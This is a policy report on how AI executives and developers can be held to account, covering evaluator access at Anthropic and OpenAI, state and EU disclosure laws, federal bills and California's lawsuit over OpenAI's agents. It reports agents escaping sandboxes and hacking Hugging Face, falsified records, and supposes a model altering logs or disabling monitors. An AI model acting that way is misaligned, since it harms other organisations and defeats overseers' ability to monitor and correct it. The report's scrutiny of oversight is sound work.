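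The European directive would protect Osei only if he reported a breach, but leaving a grave danger alone may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. He would still have to use an internal channel or an authority first, unless the danger to the public was imminent or manifest or he had good reason to fear retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco probably could not enforce any of this against an American employer.

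Grassley's bill would deal best with a danger that breaks no law, because it expressly covers a failure to respond to a danger. But it does not name outside evaluators either, so an employee who wants to speak to an evaluator depends mainly on whether, and on what terms, the company permits it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had bargained for significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

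Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, data and records needed for an agreed task |
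| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal material and, in most cases, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, most staff, and anything outside the agreed task |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI may request one |
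| Right to publish | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Assessors publish after OpenAI's redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Funding | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; terms for the others not reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

Employees help an outside evaluator most when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Osei would be much safer at Anthropic, as long as the company kept encouraging this.

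UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the wiki incident, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Requiring assessors to tell the company about these approaches will deter nervous employees, who are often the ones with something to report.

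OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for caution. METR works with several competing developers. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Anthropic gives a similar reason for withholding its model architecture.

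OpenAI's arrangement still falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to retract it quietly. He has a grievance, but people without one, including Von Arx and thezvi, reached much the same view. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, including internal incidents. Instead, the first assessment covered the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI and METR provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring, without settling its scope.

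Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. The company has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" have examined a model therefore needs to know which tier they were in.

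Financial dependence on developers is less of a concern with METR than with most auditors. Donations fund METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could financially withstand losing a developer's goodwill. But its research partly depends on free access and computing from the companies. Goodfire is in a weaker position to act as a check, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down.

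Most of OpenAI's engagements with assessors are short, so the company can drop an assessor that displeases it by not arranging another engagement. Anthropic's arrangement has no announced end date, but it is voluntary, so the company could presumably withdraw the access.

### A test of what an evaluator can expose

METR had already done a similar job at Anthropic under separate terms. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have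 told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, but it expressed more confidence than the company had, which makes it a mild case of selective disclosure. No outsider could have known this without reading both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought that these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this on 5 November, shortly before selling shares to the public, when an executive might have preferred not to disclose it.

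Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the methods, but it less clearly justifies withholding the size of the effect. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also affected METR's more detailed estimates.

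A right to object publicly is still valuable. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's earlier review of another part of the same risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, METR might have had no published review in which to disclose it.

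METR's new arrangement with Anthropic would probably expose an executive who lied about models and safeguards. If Anthropic's chief executive announced that no Claude model had tried to disable its monitors that quarter, and the records showed that one had, METR could read the records, question the engineers and publish the contradiction. Anthropic could remove technical details but not the finding.

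It would work much less well if he admitted the incident but falsely claimed nobody had told him. To disprove that, METR would need his messages or notes of his meetings, and access equivalent to a risk team's may not include them. Legal advice is excluded altogether. If a chief executive told a colleague that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a review, as Mira Murati says Altman once told her, the evaluators could not see the document most likely to settle whether that was true.

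OpenAI's arrangement could expose a smaller set of falsehoods. Apollo is testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. If Altman asserted this and Apollo found otherwise, Apollo could publish its conclusion. OpenAI could withhold some of the evidence, but it has agreed not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. None of the four assessors' work covers most other subjects executives might lie about, such as how they responded to a warning or how much computing power a safety team received. As thezvi notes, none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

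Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions. Outsiders can then ask about the missing information, but OpenAI may also be able to work out who on the short list of approved employees shared it.

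Evaluators can contradict a statement only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An executive who says that the company's monitors catch 95% of planted faults gives evaluators such as METR a claim to check, while one who says only that the company takes monitoring seriously does not.

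A regulator could demand the figure. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Financial regulators place these examiners inside large banks, and the banks can neither choose nor dismiss them.

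## What does the law require AI companies to disclose?

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already require AI developers to disclose some information, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Developers can still choose their evaluators, unlike banks, which must admit examiners by law. Developers can show that they comply with the European act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

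California's law came first, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on aligning most of her state's law with it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE text from the New York State Senate. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

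| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties mainly above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
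| Must give only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or the framework | The same | Fines for misleading answers to the regulator |
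| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

Under both state laws, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a safety promise written there is no longer purely voluntary. But this also gives companies a reason to use the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues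 found in many frameworks, since a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can't break that promise by failing to pause.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore usually know when something is missing.

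The public learns much less about incidents. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised totals, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later. The public will be able to see how many incidents were reported in California, but not which companies were responsible.

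The ban on misleading statements is potentially the most useful rule for judging executives because it can catch selective disclosure as well as lies, but it is narrow. If Hale tells customers that her file-tidying agent has never deleted a file, neither state's AI law applies, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk. Customers would have to rely on ordinary consumer law. The ban also applies to the company, not to Hale personally, and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller developers must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the fines apply only to large ones.

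European fines could be far larger. For a single violation, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1 million in California, or 0.01% of its revenue, but up to $300 million in Europe.

### One break-in under three laws

Suppose a large developer is testing a new model in spring 2027, when all three sets of rules will apply. On 1 March the model breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Staff notice on 8 March.

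Neither state law would require a report on those facts. Both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in four ways:

- someone gets at the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

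The break-in doesn't meet the first or third definition because nobody was hurt. It almost certainly doesn't meet the second either, because a harmless break-in is far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth might apply if the model also altered its logs to hide the break-in. Suppose an engineer discovers this on 11 March, and the company concludes on 18 March that it was a critical safety incident.

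| Law | Break-in alone | Break-in and altered logs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Due 2 April, if discovery means the conclusion of 18 March; due 26 March, if it means the engineer's finding |
| RAISE Act | No report | Due 14 March, if the engineer's finding was enough for a reasonable belief |
| EU code | Due 13 March, if the breach is serious and the rules cover the model | Due 13 March, on the same conditions |

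New York's deadline is stricter mainly because of when it starts. A company can put off formally concluding that an incident happened, but it is harder to deny having learned facts that would lead a reasonable person to that conclusion. Route Fifty reports that Hochul's proposal would have kept California's 15-day deadline and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened.

The answer under European law is less certain. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, grave harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. A harmless break-in may fit none of these. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and requires developers to report within five days of learning that their model was involved, hence the 13 March date in the table. But the act exempts research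 and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the developer could argue that the rules don't cover an unreleased test model. The AI Office could reply that the code covers a model's whole life, including its training. The developer's argument would be weaker if the model were a version of one already on the market.

Every deadline runs from when the company learns something, so none starts on 1 March. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report than one that notices the attack at once, although it may have broken its own safety framework by missing the attack. Neither state law requires the developer to tell the company whose computers its model entered. Both require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but nobody is in danger here.

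The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 raises the same difficulty with the fourth definition. The falsified records that METR found look like an attempt to deceive the developer, but they were small in scale, so OpenAI could argue that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The exception for deliberate tests of deception would probably not help the company, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. RAISE had not yet taken effect, and if OpenAI filed a report in California, the public has no right to see it.

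### What executives can still keep to themselves

Lawmakers aimed SB 53 and RAISE at rare disasters, and some of the most serious cases so far fall outside both laws. Neither law's definition of a critical safety incident covers a company's failure to warn police about a user such as Jesse Van Rootselaar, or rules that let a chatbot flirt with children. Other laws deal with some everyday harms, but few of them require a company to disclose what its executives knew.

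New York comes closest to requiring disclosure of executives' financial interests. A large private developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. If Hale owned 4% of a private company worth $100 billion, her $4 billion stake would not appear in the filing. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold rises to 50%, though securities law requires separate disclosures. The filing covers only ownership of the developer, so it would omit investments like Sam Altman's in companies that do business with OpenAI, which are the kind most likely to bias a decision.

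None of the laws requires a company to tell the public or a regulator that its own safety staff opposed a release. The whistleblower provisions let employees report some dangers to the authorities, but employees must decide to do so themselves. If three engineers object to a release and executives overrule them, the published report can truthfully summarise the test results without mentioning the disagreement.

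The rules only partly require companies to explain why they release a model. The state laws require a company to describe its general procedure for reviewing risks before a launch, but not to explain why it approved a particular model. Under the European code, signatories must tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. This could be very useful to a regulator, but the full explanation is confidential and covers only severe risks, so a company need not disclose that it hurried a launch to beat a competitor.

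### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". They were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they committed their companies to four layers of control:

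1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

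The third commitment goes further than the state laws. A company can comply with SB 53 by describing how it uses any outside assessor, whereas the signatories promised to use one. The fourth could also matter because it lets the auditor reach directors without going through the chief executive.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcer and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), include no deadline and no promise to publish the auditors' findings, so a company could carry out all four without telling the public anything.

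California's law can make some of this enforceable. If a large developer writes the four layers into its published safety framework and then fails to follow them, the state attorney general can seek a fine. A signatory that intends to follow the layers would lose little by including them.

### The argument over self-regulation

Zuckerberg defended the accord the next day in a post that The Western Journal reproduced. He called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audit and review. He thought this should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

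Huang's signature commits Nvidia to the same four layers but doesn't explain his reasons. Altman, who left the signing to Brockman, has a less clear position. He told senators in 2025 that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous", yet NDTV Profit reports that he and Amodei have pushed for government guardrails. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with an essay of 12 September in which Amodei called for slower development. Trump rejected such calls two days later, describing the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

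The best practical argument for self-regulation is that companies can adopt controls at once and revise them whenever their models change, while Congress has struggled to pass anything. Lawmakers may also write bad rules for a technology they do not understand. Senator Rand Paul made this point about a proposal to require emergency shutdown switches, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

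These are good reasons to let developers choose their own technical methods, but much weaker reasons to let executives decide whether to disclose a failure. An engineer may know better than any official how to monitor a model. A chief executive whose product has failed, however, has a conflict of interest in deciding whether customers should know.

Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 accord is just as hard for outsiders to check. Still, the accord may have added to the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. Both gave outside evaluators more access within seven weeks of signing it, although they had already promised to do so.

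Senator Josh Hawley objects to letting companies write the rules. The day after the signing, he told a Senate hearing that an AI agent is a product and that its makers should pay if they build it recklessly and it causes serious harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also opposed an exemption from competition law that would let AI companies work together. The accord's signatories had just agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Liability would give executives a stronger motive to prevent harm, but it could make them more reluctant to write down bad news that a court might later obtain.

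Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report from July. This may be the most telling objection, though Clark made it before the accord existed. He was not replying to Zuckerberg, and his company later signed the accord. But his remark applies to the four layers, because each board committee can make its own company fix a problem but cannot slow down a competitor.

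### Bills before Congress

Three pending bills would replace some of these voluntary commitments with federal duties. None has become law.

| Bill | What companies would have to disclose | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model information and risk plans to the public; incidents to the government; evidence to outside auditors | Before a House committee; sponsors revising it in late November |
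| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents to the government | Introduced in the House in July; still under consideration in mid-September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Detailed information about a model to the Energy Department before release | Introduced in the Senate; no vote expected as of mid-September |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a national version of SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. Developers' duties would grow with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee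 hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about control. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a dangerous incident, such as the system hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. But according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to systems that a company offers to outside users and that bring in at least $500 million a year. The test model in the break-in example earns nothing, so the bill might not apply to the company, just as the state laws did not. Paul blocked a separate shutdown bill, Senator John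 Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give officials information before a release instead of after an accident, which is its main advantage over SB 53's incident reports. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) that the Energy Department could end up nationalising the most capable models, which would discourage companies from building them. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. But senators did not expect Hawley's safety bill to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

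Senate negotiators drafted a broader compromise bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later, on the day executives signed the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

### Attempts to override state law

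Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most requirements in the United States come from state laws. Opponents have tried several times to block or override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws.

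None of these moves is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Federal pressure may still weaken state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while it faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

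Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal government would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But on 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For example, if Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one.

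The industry has a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned at a debate in December that conflicting state requirements are costly, especially for small businesses. This concern applies less to frontier disclosure, because SB 53 and RAISE share most of their wording and put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, so any bill that overrides state law will need their support.

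## Can legislators, attorneys general and courts compel answers?

The new disclosure laws do not require AI executives to reveal who objected to a release or what they themselves knew at the time, so outsiders who want those facts have to ask for them. Legislators, attorneys general, regulators and people who sue can all question an executive, but they differ in what they can do if the executive refuses to answer or lies.

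### From a letter to discovery

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The penalties below come mainly from American federal law, and states have similar ones for their own proceedings.

| Method | Who can use it | Cost of refusing | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Anyone | Bad publicity, and perhaps a subpoena later | Up to five years in prison, if the reply goes to a federal agency or a congressional committee's investigation |
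| Closed meeting or interview | Legislators and investigators | The same as for a letter | The same as for a letter, even without an oath |
| Sworn testimony | Committees, agencies and courts | None for a witness who was only invited | Up to five years in prison for perjury |
| Subpoena | Committees, the Federal Trade Commission, attorneys general and parties to a lawsuit | A court order, then punishment for contempt; up to a year in jail for defying Congress | The same as for testimony; destroying documents can be obstruction |
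| Discovery | Each side in a lawsuit | A judge can impose costs, treat disputed facts as proved or decide the case against the company | Perjury, and the loss of the jury's trust |

A false answer is a crime only if the speaker knows it is false and it matters to the inquiry. The law on unsworn statements covers investigations under a committee's authority, so an executive who misleads a committee chairman probably takes a bigger legal risk than one who misleads a group of members writing without that authority.

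Refusing a subpoena is often less risky than it sounds. Congress normally has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department can decline. Former Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months for defying House subpoenas, but a Democratic administration prosecuted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general must ask a judge to enforce their demands, which gives a company time to object. Executives may also refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, although a company cannot withhold its records on that ground. The right to refuse could matter at OpenAI, because Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

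Suppose an engineer had emailed Hale, the chief executive from the earlier examples, to warn her that the file-tidying agent deletes files. If a senator writes to ask whether anyone raised concerns before the launch, Hale's lawyers can reply that the company takes all concerns seriously. The senator doesn't know about the email, so he has nothing to follow up. In a lawsuit, the customer's lawyer gets the email before questioning Hale. If she says she never read it, the lawyer can ask for the record of when she opened it.

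Informal contact can still achieve something when the questioner also has legal powers. After users' deaths, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, MLex reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also spoke privately with Sam Altman about children's use of chatbots and was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The public did not hear what Altman told him, so it could not judge whether he had reason to be encouraged.

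### Congress's letters to OpenAI

On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter about the Hugging Face break-in. He asked for answers to 16 questions and records of how OpenAI handles misbehaving agents, all by 1 October, CNA reported. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his most serious charge, that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. METR's inquiry could not settle this because the question was outside its agreed scope.

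In a separate letter to Altman on the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted the outside audit and that changes to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had made the model harder to audit (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). Another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models.

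In OpenAI's public response, spokesman Nate Evans said the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report on what happened", according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). This did not address the senators' complaint that the published account was incomplete. OpenAI may have told the subcommittee more in private, but no answers to Hawley's 16 questions appear to have become public.

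Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended with no agreement on next steps. Painter was well informed about the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI's staff could have explained why the tests restarted on 7 July.

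On 31 August, OpenAI did answer an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. Casar learned of those warnings from The New York Times four weeks later. Whether the omission was evasive depends on what he had asked. If he had asked only about the break-in and the repairs, OpenAI could have answered every question without mentioning the warnings.

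On 29 October, Casar and 19 colleagues wrote again with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. They asked about the three dismissed researchers and wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. No reply to this letter appears to have become public either.

The Democrats could not force OpenAI to answer because they were in the minority. They will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, so his inquiry will continue only if Democrats want it to.

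The new majority will also have to choose between private and public questioning. House committees arranged a transcribed interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 1 December. Committee staff can ask detailed follow-up questions for hours in such an interview, while a hearing gives each member only a few minutes. But the public sees the transcript only if the committee releases it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, called the interview "critical" but said it should not replace a public hearing. Jim Himes of the Intelligence Committee complained that his committee had been left out.

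### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta moved faster than Congress. He announced a formal investigation of the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and describing the steps it had taken. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena.

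California's lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls, as defendants, with room to add up to 100 others. Altman is not a named defendant. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims.

The first is a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In such cases, the state generally needs to show that the public was likely to be deceived. It does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive, so it could win without establishing what a particular executive knew.

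The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the danger outweighs the testing's social value. This claim looks harder to win, because most of those people have not been harmed. But it suits the remedy California wants, since a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it.

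The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's assurances with what the state says happened. Some of this is already public, but the rest depends on documents that outsiders have not seen.

| Assurance, as California describes it | Why California calls it misleading | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested its models under strict control and constant oversight | Staff missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's own report lists signs in May, June and early July |
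| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | Agents escaped and attacked other organisations | OpenAI admits the escape and the attack on Hugging Face |
| It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development | It removed safeguards during tests and broke its own internal policies | OpenAI admits turning off some safeguards; proving a breach of policy will take internal records |

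The state also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most important new fact in the lawsuit, and it emerged because an official with legal powers asked. However, International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The count could include both break-ins and cases in which an agent briefly reached a forbidden website, and outsiders cannot tell how many of each there were.

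Parts of California's complaint are open to challenge. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, an internal alert on 19 July led staff to the connection, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. This difference matters to whether the company's own monitoring eventually worked, though it has little bearing on whether OpenAI was careless.

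Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling him as well. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief officials repeatedly without giving them the internal records they requested. A judge will be able to compare the requests with what OpenAI handed over.

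In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about enforcement, since other companies' agents have broken into systems too, but a weaker defence to the claims themselves. If every laboratory knew that agents misbehave in this way, OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, as California alleges.

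Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, probably because its narrow definitions would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Unfair Competition Law is broader and does not require the state to show a catastrophic risk. It also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it.

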